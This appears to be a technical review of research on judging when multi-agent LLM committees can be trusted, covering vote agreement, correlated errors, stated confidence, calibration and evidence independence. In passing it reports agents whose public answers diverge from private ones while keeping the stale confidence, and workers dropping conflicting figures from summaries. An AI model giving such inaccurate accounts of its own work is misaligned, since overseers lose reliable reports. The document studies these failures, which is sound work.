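Equivalent answers are harder to merge when they are code, because two correct fixes can share almost no text. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tests a measure of agreement that doesn't compare text. The paper's models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer sends each token (a short piece of text) through only a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. Two fixes count as similar if the model sends them through similar experts.

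The test set was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software bugs with hidden tests that determine whether a fix works. An agent built on gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b made four attempts at each bug. Chen and colleagues recorded which experts the model used on each finished fix, but only for the quarter of tokens that were least predictable to the model. Most code is routine syntax, and in a sample of the agent's last steps this quarter accounted for a median of 72% of the total surprise, the sum of −log probability over all tokens. Each fix's score was its average similarity to the other attempts at the same bug.

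Expert similarity ranked a working fix above a failing one with an AUC of 0.66, where chance is 0.5. Overlap between the changed lines of code reached 0.64, but only on pairs where it gave the two fixes different scores. When ties were included, text overlap scored 0.52 and expert similarity 0.58, so 0.66 is the more favourable of two estimates for expert similarity. The two measures did about equally well at choosing which fix to submit. Submitting the fix that agreed most with the others solved 48.2% of the bugs with expert similarity and 48.0% with text overlap, compared with 44.9% for a random choice.

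This AUC compares attempts at the same bug, and only for bugs where some attempts worked and others failed, so it does not measure discrimination between cases. It shows that agreement can help choose which of four fixes to submit, but not that it can help decide whether to submit any of them. For about 39% of the bugs, none of the attempts worked, and the AUC does not show whether agreement was lower on those.

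Agreement was usually less informative among proposals with a shared history. Within each attempt, the model generated 16 candidates for every next action from the same starting point. For code edits, a candidate's average similarity to the others predicted whether it led to a working fix with an AUC of only 0.56. All 16 candidates are based on the same files and test output, so if the agent misread an error message ten steps earlier and opened the wrong file, they may all agree on how to edit it. Four separate attempts would share that mistake only if each made it independently.

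The pattern has an exception on shorter edits, where similarity at the least predictable tokens reached 0.69, compared with 0.52 on longer ones. Shared history weakens agreement as evidence but does not always make it useless. This also fits the web-agent results, where every vote came from a shared history.

In the release committee, approval from five agents that investigate separately is better evidence than approval from five agents that receive the same summary of the test results. The votes could be identical in both cases, with an entropy of zero.

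### The same split under different communication patterns

Agents can also come to share a history by talking to one another. Huang and colleagues ran their agents on the same questions under five communication patterns:

- Independent: no agent sees another's answer.
- Debate: every agent answers, sees all the other answers and may revise its own.
- Chain: the agents answer in turn, and each sees all the earlier answers.
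- Hub: one agent sees the answers of all the others, which work alone.
- Tree: agents at the bottom answer alone, and each agent above sees the answers of two below it.

They identify two opposite errors in reading majority share as a probability. The share is too low when the wrong agents scatter over many answers, as in the 3–1–1 vote, and too high when agents have persuaded one another of the same wrong answer. Their main illustration compares independent agents on GSM8K with a chain of agents on TruthfulQA, so the questions differ as well as the communication. The committee was right on about 95% of the GSM8K questions and 21% of the TruthfulQA questions. Independent agents were right on only 20% of the TruthfulQA questions, so the type of question explains much of the contrast.

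Comparing the same agents on the same questions gives cleaner evidence. In the chain on TruthfulQA, 32% of the agents that had been right alone became wrong, and 9% of those that had been wrong became right. Most agents had been wrong alone, so these changes nearly cancelled, and average accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points. An operator who looked only at accuracy would miss these changes. The chain mostly helped on GSM8K, where 55% of wrong agents became right and 6% of right ones became wrong.

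Communication also made agents succeed and fail together more often. For two independent agents built on different models with different prompts, the estimated correlation between being right or wrong was 0.35. A chain added 0.18, debate 0.12, a tree 0.07 and a hub 0.01. Using the same model added 0.10 and using the same prompt 0.01, so giving five prompts to one model provides little independence. (The paper also lists the share of variation explained by a common model as 0.00%, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.10.)

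Their method, CAGE-Cal, is meant to include all this in the estimate. It runs the committee twice on each question, once with communication and once without, and represents each run as a network of agents. The links record which agents could see each other's answers and how often each pair had been right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. The network also groups agents that share a model, a prompt or an answer. A trained neural network condenses each run into a list of numbers. The method then predicts the probability that the committee is right from the two lists, their difference and the name of the benchmark.

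Huang and colleagues split 500 questions from each benchmark into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. On the test questions, CAGE-Cal had a calibration error of 0.056 and an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.07 and 0.73 for recalibrated majority share. When they left one communication pattern out of training and tested on it, the AUROC still averaged 0.82.

The comparison with a run without communication contributed little of this gain. A simpler model using summary statistics of the votes and confidences reached an AUROC of 0.748. Adding the network of the communicating agents raised this to 0.813, and adding the run without communication raised it to 0.819, an increase smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Some of the improvement may come from recognizing the kind of question. The network includes a numerical summary of each answer's meaning and the records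 from similar questions, and the largest gain, from 0.66 to 0.90, was on BIG-Bench Hard, which combines 23 different tasks. On GSM8K the AUROC rose by only 0.01. The experiment supports recording which agent saw what, but it is weaker evidence for doing a second run on every question.

### How often different models make the same mistake

The usual remedy for correlated errors is to use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest measurement of how well this works. It reports how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, this happened 60% of the time on average, against 33% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard whose questions mostly have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

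More accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. On HELM, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models' mistakes about 5 percentage points more often, while sharing a developer added 2 points. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of this similarity. If the official answer is wrong, two strong models that both give the true answer will be counted as making the same error.

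These rates apply only when both models are wrong, so estimating a committee's reliability also requires knowing how often that happens. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that combines both quantities. It is the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong.

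Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, and they give the same wrong answer in a third of those cases. When they agree, they are therefore right 98% of the time. Now suppose instead that both are wrong 10% of the time and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the average rate on HELM. Both are then right 70% of the time and they share a wrong answer 6% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 92% of the time. The combined measure rises from 0.04 to 0.20, although each model is still wrong on 20% of questions.

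Kim and colleagues' models are now old, and more recent results are smaller or harder to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but weaker models can also outvote the best one without them. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the group knows the answers. If the questions have four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of them.

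### When to record the votes

The safest time to record a vote is after an agent has done its own investigation and before it sees any other agent's answer. In a debate this needs no extra step because the first round is already private. In a chain only the first agent answers privately, so the operator would have to ask each later agent for a separate vote before showing it the earlier answers. The final votes are worth recording too, because comparing them with the first votes shows whether a 5–0 result was unanimous from the start or began as 3–2. Each record should include the model the agent used and the answers it had seen.

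Private votes can still all be wrong in the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found six that all four models answered wrongly. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, and flawed questions could account for some of the shared errors. But whenever independent agents all give the same wrong answer because of a shared misconception, the entropy is zero, as it is when they are all correct.

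Another model added to check the committee's answers may miss mistakes that it would also make. Kim and colleagues graded models by comparing their answers with those of a judge model instead of the official answers. Each judge overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Disagreement scores also can't rank unanimous decisions, because they all have the same score. In the web-agent experiment, about 40% of steps had an entropy of zero. If the release committee is unanimous on 60 releases out of 100, the vote can't show which of the 60 are most likely to be wrong. The operator can estimate the error rate of that group by checking a random sample of unanimous decisions against their outcomes. Deferring only split votes wouldn't produce that sample, because reviewers would see no unanimous decisions.

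## Experiments on stated confidence and its spread

Stated confidence can distinguish decisions that have the same vote count. Five approvals of a release at 0.95 confidence and five at 0.55 are both unanimous, but if the stated confidences are informative, the case for release is much weaker in the second. A committee's confidences can be described by their level, usually the average, and their spread, which is how much the agents' probabilities for the same proposition differ.

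### Put every agent on the same proposition

Four agents on the release committee vote for approval with stated confidences of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the security agent votes for rejection with 0.90. The standard deviation of these confidences is about 0.06, which looks like near-perfect agreement. If all five are expressed as probabilities that approval is right, the security agent's 0.90 becomes 0.10 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.29.

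Subtracting the security agent's confidence from 1 works because there are only two options. With four options, an agent's 0.90 confidence in option B would not determine how the other 0.10 is divided among A, C and D. The operator can assume an even division, but asking every agent for a probability for each option is safer.

### What averaging gains

Let *p*ᵢ be agent *i*'s probability that the release is sound, *m* the average of these probabilities, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the release is sound and 0 if not. Then

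(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*p*ᵢ − *m*)²

The squared error of the average equals the average member's squared error minus the variance. To see why, write *p*ᵢ − *y* as (*p*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *y*), square it and average over the agents. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. The release committee has *m* = 0.68 and a variance of 0.087, which gives:

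| | Release is sound | Release is not sound |
|---|---|---|
| Average member's squared error | 0.189 | 0.549 |
| Variance | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Difference | 0.102 | 0.462 |

The differences match 0.32² and 0.68², the squared errors of the average itself.

So the average never does worse than its typical member, and its advantage grows with the spread. But high spread doesn't make a case more reliable, because spread raises the members' own errors by exactly the amount the formula subtracts. Five agents that all gave 0.68 would have no variance, and their average would still have a squared error of 0.102 if the release were sound. The identity compares an average with its own members on a single case, so it can't be used to rank cases.

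If anything, high spread is a bad sign for a committee that uses its average confidence, *m*, as its score. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed *m*(1 − *m*), so a committee with a standard deviation of 0.29 can't have an average above about 0.90. If the average is calibrated, its expected squared error is also *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.22 for an average of 0.68 and only 0.05 for an average of 0.95.

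### Unsure agents and opposed agents

An average of 0.68 can come from five agents that are all unsure or from confident agents that contradict one another. Vote entropy has a counterpart for a single probability *p*, which can separate the two:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

and the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

*H*(*m*) = average of *H*(*p*ᵢ) + disagreement

The disagreement term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each agent's probability and the committee's average. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the release, 0.43 of the total 0.63 comes from the agents' own uncertainty and 0.20 from disagreement. If all five agents had said 0.68, the total would still be 0.63, but all of it would come from their own uncertainty. The operator might then run more tests, whereas with the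 actual committee they might ask what the security agent found.

Individual entropy can include uncertainty that better information would remove, although it is commonly interpreted as uncertainty that nobody can remove. For example, five agents may all be unsure because none of them opened the test log, which might settle the matter. Disagreement is commonly interpreted as the uncertainty that better information could settle, but, as with votes, it can be zero when all the agents share a mistake. With only two options, the total entropy depends only on the average, *m*, so the only information entropy adds to *m* is how that total divides between individual entropy and disagreement.

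Errors in the stated confidences also distort the split. Suppose past outcomes show that agents who state 0.90 are right only 75% of the time, and the operator corrects for this by halving the log-odds of every agent's probability. The standard deviation then falls from 0.29 to 0.18 and disagreement falls from 0.20 to 0.07, so about two-thirds of the apparent disagreement came from overconfidence.

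### Confidence and the willingness to commit

All of these formulas treat an agent's stated confidence as an estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested that assumption. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that it would face a further choice. It then saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a fictitious user or replied "I don't know."

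Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs from the same ratings. One measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separated answers the model committed to from answers it withheld. Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for commitment averaged 0.16 higher.

Four of the eight models answered without extended reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B with thinking switched off. Their confidence ratings on a labelled scale predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. A score based on the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and on average it predicted commitment and correctness about equally well. For stated confidence, the gap between predicting commitment and predicting correctness was just as large in the four models that reasoned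 before answering: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Think, a preview version of Gemini Flash 3, and Qwen 3 again, with thinking switched on.

The gap could arise even if a model had a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. If the model committed whenever that estimate was high enough, the estimate would predict commitment very well and correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

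Kumaran argues that noise alone would have predicted neither result. That holds only if the noise doesn't affect the decision to commit, since a model that acts on a noisy estimate also acts on its noise. Under both interpretations, part of each committee member's stated confidence varies with its willingness to stand by its answer and doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Gemma 4's internal activations also provide some evidence of this. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on activations recorded just after the model answered and before any mention of the later choice. The classifiers predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66.

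Stated confidence still predicted correctness better than chance, and in the reasoning models it beat the option probabilities in four of seven comparisons. Those models do much of their reasoning before the final answer, so the probability of the answer itself reflects little of their uncertainty. But two agents that state 0.90 and 0.75 may judge the release the same way and differ only in how readily they commit.

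### Ranking cases and ranking agents

Some committees use confidence to decide which agent speaks. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) audited a design in which each agent privately reports an answer and a confidence, and the most confident agent writes the next public message. Their main data come from 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems, each discussed by three copies of gpt-oss-120b. They repeated the audit with Gemma 4 31B and with biology questions.

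| Model and subject | Average stated confidence | Answers right | AUROC | Most confident agent right | Random agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mathematics | 79% | 52% | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 73% | 59% | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 88% | 49% | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 84% | 49% | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

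The last two columns give the share of discussion rounds in which each rule picked a correct answer. In both Gemma settings, picking an agent at random beat picking the most confident one, by 5.6 percentage points in biology and 11.2 in mathematics.

Overconfidence was easy to correct. Jiang and colleagues fitted a rising step function from stated confidence to observed accuracy on half of the problems and applied it to the other half. For gpt-oss-120b on mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.278 to 0.008, while the AUROC stayed at 0.72. Before the correction, acting only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 meant accepting 75% of answers, of which 59% were right. After the correction, the same threshold accepted 14% of answers, of which 91% were right.

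Like any relabelling of this kind, the correction could not repair a poor ranking. For Gemma on mathematics, higher confidence went with wrong answers slightly more often than with right ones, and the correction could only reduce the differences between the scores. The corrected scores had a calibration error of 0.001 and an AUROC of 0.53, similar to the constant estimator.

Even the AUROC of 0.72 overstates how well confidence can choose between agents. It pools answers to easy and hard problems, so confidence can get a high AUROC just by being higher on easy problems. In rounds where the agents gave both right and wrong answers, Jiang and colleagues' measure of whether the right answers had higher confidence was 0.57, where 0.5 means no signal. Weighting votes by confidence picked a right answer in 50.1% of rounds, compared with 49.6% for a plain majority vote.

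They also trained a model to predict which answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.81, but it chose between agents no better than raw confidence did, because its strongest input was the discussion round number, which is the same for every agent in a round. The round number could still help estimate reliability, which requires ranking cases rather than agents.

The audit also found that, on mathematics, the chosen gpt-oss agent's public message gave a different answer from its private one in 20.4% of cases. In those cases, its stated confidence referred to the private answer, which it had dropped. An operator should store each confidence with the answer it refers to and ask for a new confidence if the answer changes.

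### The correction depends on the model and the role

A single correction for overconfidence won't suit every agent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

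The researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated cases, instead of asking for a number. In one condition, the prompt gave the accuracy of a simple rule for that kind of case, and they measured how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. In another, the prompt omitted the accuracy, and they found the level that matched the new escalation rate. If a model escalated as often as it had at 90%, they took its confidence in its own accuracy to be 90%. The method assumes that omitting the figure affected the model's behaviour only by changing this confidence.

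By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Models from the same family could err in opposite directions. Llama 4 Maverick was mostly overconfident, while the older Llama 3.3 70B was mostly underconfident. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an inferred accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low for one group of loan decisions to 27 points too high for one group of comments it had to classify as toxic or not.

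These differences can produce spread unrelated to the case. Average inferred accuracy ran from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, although the models' actual average accuracies were all between 75% and 80%. If their stated confidences differed as much, a committee of those two would typically show a gap of 21 points even when both had the same grounds for their answers. The operator should therefore correct each agent's confidence using its own record, preferably on the same kind of question, before calculating the spread.

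The study also suggests that estimating the probability is harder than applying the act-or-defer rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt and compare expected costs. It then made the right choice almost every time, even in a domain absent from its training. When the prompt omitted the accuracy, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly about 84% of the time. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, making 0.75 the correct threshold for acting, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

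How well an agent's confidence predicts its failures may also depend on its role. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one GPT-4o-mini agent, the Constructor, argue for a score range for a student essay, and another, the Auditor, challenge the argument. They measured the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, rather than its stated confidence. A GPT-5-mini judge separately flagged critical failures such as invented evidence or contradictions. Token probabilities detected the flagged failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor.

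Those figures are preliminary and probably flattering, since each averages the best results from a search over many possible measures on two sets of essays. They also concern the quality of an argument as one judge model saw it, and not whether the final score was right. Still, the Auditor's token probabilities ran about 0.05 below the Constructor's through the middle of their responses, perhaps because there are more ways to criticize an argument than to continue one. A critic and a proposer could therefore differ in confidence without disagreeing about the essay. The release committee's security agent has a similar job to the Auditor's, so its 0.90 may need a different correction from an approver's 0.90. (It may also weigh the same facts differently because of its mandate.)

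### Requiring a high average and a low spread

*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) tests both the level and the spread of judges' scores to check a model's reasoning about an image one step at a time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposes three possible next steps, and three judges built on the same model score each step from 0 to 1. One judge compares the step with the image, another checks its logic, and the third checks its relevance to the question. All three judges score the same proposition, that the step is valid.

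The method first moves the scores towards one another. If ŝᵢ is judge *i*'s original score, its adjusted score *s*ᵢ satisfies

*s*ᵢ = (average of the other judges' adjusted scores + λᵢŝᵢ) / (1 + λᵢ)

where λᵢ sets how strongly the judge holds to its original score. It is 1.5 for the image judge, 1.0 for the logic judge and 0.8 for the relevance judge. A step passes if the average adjusted score is above 0.6 and the scores' average distance from it, which Sinha and colleagues call dispersion, is below 0.1.

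Three scores of 0.7 have no dispersion and pass. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 also average 0.7, but their dispersion after adjustment is about 0.11, so the step fails. For the release committee, the result of the test without the adjustment again depends on which proposition the scores refer to. The raw confidences average 0.84 with a dispersion of 0.05 and would pass, but the probabilities that approval is right average 0.68 with a dispersion of 0.23 and would fail.

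Average accuracy on six benchmarks of visual reasoning was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No checking of steps | 66.31% |
| Reject steps with high variance, then take the highest average | 67.65% |
| Take the step with the highest average | 68.70% |
| VERDICT | 70.15% |

Rejecting steps for high variance did worse than ignoring variance. Sinha and colleagues also tried the double test on unadjusted scores, and the result was 2.59 to 2.95 points below the full method. The full method beat plain averaging by at most 2.57 points on any benchmark, so the unadjusted double test was probably worse than plain averaging too.

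Some of VERDICT's gain may come from giving one judge more weight than the others. Sinha and colleagues state that the adjustment leaves the average unchanged, but in their example it rises from 0.70 to 0.71. The formula preserves the average weighted by λ, so the image judge counts for more. If the image judge gives 0.2 and the others give 0.9, the adjustment lowers the average from 0.67 to 0.62. If the relevance judge gives the 0.2 instead, the average rises to 0.70. Swapping the λ values of those two judges cut accuracy on one benchmark from 59.0% to 57.3%, below the 58.3% from plain averaging.

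The rest of the evidence suggests that spread is a moderate signal. Removing the rejection step lowered the score by 0.26 to 1.08 points, while choosing at random among the accepted steps lowered it by 1.17 to 2.17. Spread alone separated right chains of reasoning from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.66. VERDICT never defers. When no step passes, which happened about 15% of the time, it takes the one with the highest average minus spread and continues. The experiment therefore supports using spread to choose between steps, but it doesn't test whether a limit on spread makes it safe to act on the final answer.

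### Discounting confidence that fails a check

Another approach is to improve each agent's confidence estimate before combining it with the others. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) describes MARC, which discounts the confidence each agent states. MARC prompts four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as specialists in different fields of medicine. Each copy answers a multiple-choice question, explains its answer and states a confidence *C*.

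For each specialist, the model then writes four questions about factual claims in the explanation. It answers them once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If *I* is the share of questions on which the two answers differ, the new score is

*S* = *C*(1 − *I*)

A confidence of 0.90 falls to 0.675 when one in four comparisons is a mismatch. MARC compares answers by the words they share, so it can count a correct paraphrase as a mismatch.

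The option with the largest total *S* wins. If the specialists are split, MARC reports a confidence of

*v* × (mean *S* of the supporters) + (1 − *v*) × (lowest *S* among the supporters)

where *v* is the winning option's share of the vote. Three supporters out of four with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.525, so a weak supporter counts against the decision. If all four agree, however, MARC reports the highest *S* and ignores the spread.

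Martinez tested the parts separately on four sets of questions, chosen mostly because the specialists disagreed on them. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

| Questions | One agent | One agent, checked | Four agents | Four agents, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 100 | 0.374 / 0.537 | 0.185 / 0.678 | 0.356 / 0.578 | 0.098 / 0.645 |
| MedQA, 250 | 0.355 / 0.574 | 0.178 / 0.556 | 0.336 / 0.587 | 0.091 / 0.630 |
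| MedMCQA, 100 | 0.469 / 0.501 | 0.323 / 0.437 | 0.392 / 0.541 | 0.237 / 0.518 |
| MedMCQA, 250 | 0.469 / 0.536 | 0.271 / 0.503 | 0.433 / 0.562 | 0.176 / 0.594 |

The check reduced calibration error everywhere, but much of the reduction came from lowering every confidence score. On the larger MedQA set, a single agent was right 54% of the time. Its average confidence fell from 0.90 before the check to 0.42 after it, so it went from overconfident to underconfident. Applying a fixed discount to every score could also have removed most of the error, without any extra questions.

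The AUROC is a better test of whether the check finds the doubtful answers, but the AUROC results are weak. With a single agent, it fell on three of the four sets. With four agents, it rose on three, but the gains were about the size of the standard error, which is nearly 0.04 for an AUROC from 250 questions. On the larger sets, the full system also took seven times as long to run as one agent.

Martinez also considered using 1 − *I* alone, without stated confidence, but reports that this did poorly where the original confidence was already well calibrated. A more basic weakness of the check is that an agent with a false belief can give the same wrong answer with and without its explanation, and so keep its full confidence. On the MedMCQA questions, which mostly test recall of facts, adding the check to four agents lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on the smaller set and 2.8 on the larger. Martinez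 proposes checking the claims against medical literature instead of against the model's own answers.

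## Experiments on the consistency of the evidence

Evidence can distinguish between decisions that have the same votes and stated confidences. However, a single "consistency" score tends to combine four properties that can fail separately.

| Property | Question | How it could fail for the release |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Does each source back the claim attached to it? | An agent cites the test report for "no failures", but the report lists three skipped tests |
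| Contradiction | Do the sources conflict? | One log gives an error rate of 0.1% and another gives 2% |
| Independence | Do the sources have separate origins? | Four agents cite the same test report |
| Completeness | Has anyone mentioned the fact that decides the case? | Nobody mentions that the tests ran on an older version |

Some of these properties conflict with each other. Four agents that cite the same accurate report will not contradict one another. Four separate checks are more likely to disagree, because each is another chance to find a problem. A score that only rewards similar evidence would therefore rate the single report higher, even though it is a weaker case for shipping.

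### One test report or four separate checks

Suppose sound and unsound releases are equally common, and a check passes 90% of sound releases and 30% of unsound ones. A pass multiplies the odds that the release is sound by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7.

If the four approving agents each ran their own check, and the security agent ran a fifth that failed, the odds that the release is sound are 3⁴ / 7, or 11.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.92. If the four approvals all rest on one test report, there was only one pass, so the odds are 3 / 7 and the probability is 0.30. The vote is four to one in both cases, and the stated confidences could be identical too. At a threshold of 0.90, the committee should ship in the first case and defer in the second.

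Multiplying odds in this way requires that the checks err independently. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) notes that when experts' information overlaps arbitrarily, the correct rule is more complex. A rough guide to partial overlap appears in *ECMR* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which gives the effective number of pieces of evidence as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between pieces. Four pieces with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, no amount of evidence is worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3 pieces. The formula describes the variance of an average of equally noisy measurements, so it can't replace the number of votes in the margin formula.

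### A controller that looks for copied support

ECMR itself is a small trained controller that decides what a committee should do next. The agents are copies of GPT-5.4 with different roles, and they answer medical exam questions (MedQA), match legal citations to the holdings they refer to (CaseHOLD) and do financial calculations (FinQA). After every step, the controller measures, among other things:

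- Answer concentration, *g*: the probability the committee currently gives its leading answer.
- Support entropy, *H*: how evenly the supporting reasons spread over distinct clusters, scaled from 0 to 1. It is 0 when every agent gives the same reason.
- Evidence independence, *I*: the average dissimilarity between pieces of evidence after duplicates are gone. ECMR compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
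- Contradiction: a count of mutually inconsistent claims, weighted by severity.

It combines the first three into a risk of false consensus:

risk = *g*(1 − *H*)(1 − *I*)

If *g* is 0.9 for the release and all four approvals cite one report, *H* and *I* are both 0 and the risk is 0.9. If instead three cite the report and the fourth cites a load test, *H* is 0.41 (dividing by the largest entropy four citations could have). If the dissimilarity between the two documents is 0.6, the risk then falls to 0.9 × 0.59 × 0.4 = 0.21.

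Embeddings measure how much pieces of evidence differ in meaning, not whether they have separate origins. Two agents that summarize different pages of one faulty report could therefore look independent, and two separate test runs with the same result could look like copies. Contradictory sources also tend to differ in meaning, so they can lower this risk score, although the controller receives contradiction as a separate input.

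From these signals the controller chooses one of seven actions: propose an answer, challenge the leading one, verify it, arbitrate between rivals, look for a different kind of evidence, correct an agent that has drifted from its role, or stop. If it chooses to stop, a second model trained on past cases estimates the probability of false consensus. If that estimate is 0.20 or higher, the controller has to pick another action. After at most six rounds, ECMR gives its leading answer anyway and records that it was forced to stop. An operator could treat that record as a reason to defer.

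Liu and colleagues report averages over 9,000 test questions:

| Method | Accuracy | False consensus | Answers with valid support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 62.1% | 40.7% | 58.0% |
| Same roles and actions in a fixed order | 80.2% | 22.0% | 83.0% |
| ECMR | 84.9% | 17.0% | 88.7% |

Most of the gain comes from having the roles and actions at all. Choosing actions from the signals instead of in a fixed order adds 4.7 points of accuracy and uses nearly twice as many tokens. The fall in false consensus adds less to the accuracy result than it seems to, because the measure counts confident answers that are wrong or unsupported and stays within three points of the plain error rate for all three methods.

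In the ablations, accuracy depended more on the evidence signals than on the popularity of the answer. It fell by 6.1 points without the evidence independence signal, 5.8 without support entropy, 5.2 without contradiction and 4.3 without answer concentration. When the researchers scrambled the link between signals and actions, accuracy fell by 11.7 points, although the discussions were only 0.7 rounds shorter.

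These figures need independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues released the 9,000 results only as aggregates and adjusted some detailed figures to match the headline averages. The paper reports 80.2% accuracy for one fixed schedule of four rounds and 74.4% for another in the ablations, which is hard to reconcile. On a separate set of 150 questions with paired answers, ECMR with its risk check scored 76.0% and direct answers scored 74.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.69). The paper also prints 50 pairs of MedQA answers, apparently from a version without the risk check. In these pairs, ECMR corrected two wrong direct answers and changed nine correct ones to wrong ones.

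### Where conflicts disappear

A controller can only react to contradictions that reach it. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced how many do. They planted 73 numerical conflicts in 11 legal due-diligence tasks, in which agents read a collection of documents and write a report of red flags. For each conflict, they changed a recurring figure in some documents but not in others. The agents didn't know about the changes.

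The researchers compared a single agent, a lead agent that could delegate reading to workers, and a lead agent that had to delegate and could not open the documents itself. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 twice under each arrangement, with similar spending, which gave each arrangement 438 chances to catch a conflict.

| Stage | Single agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
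|---|---|---|---|
| Agents have read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Lead (or single agent) has both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report contains both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flags the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Agents found the most conflicts under required delegation but flagged the fewest. The workers read both figures in 301 cases but included both in their summaries in 106 (35.2%). The lead then flagged slightly more than half of the pairs it received.

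A worker that sees only one of two conflicting figures has no reason to think that figure matters. When different workers read the two figures, their reports omitted at least one in 73.2% of cases, compared with 50.5% when one worker read both. The lead flagged 72.2% of the pairs that came from a single worker, but only 17.1% of those that arrived in separate reports. Part of that gap may arise because a worker that reports both figures has often already noticed the conflict.

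A consistency score based on final reports can therefore be too high. Of the 301 conflicts that the workers had collectively read, roughly three-quarters left no visible contradiction in the final report because it omitted at least one of the conflicting figures. A checker that read only the report would miss these conflicts, and the more the workers left out, the more consistent the report would look. A committee member's short justification for its vote is also a summary and could hide a conflict in the same way. It is safer to measure consistency using the passages and figures that each agent read, recorded before the agent condenses them.

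The experiment can't separate the effect of delegation from the effect of barring the lead from the documents. Zhang and colleagues found that optional delegation worked best, but the two GPT models created workers in fewer than half of those runs, and the workers hardly ever passed on both figures. The leads mostly did their own reading. The difference in flagged conflicts between a single agent and required delegation is also small (71 against 58) and comes from repeated runs of only 11 tasks. The loss between workers and lead is much larger and occurred with all three models.

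### When nobody mentions the decisive fact

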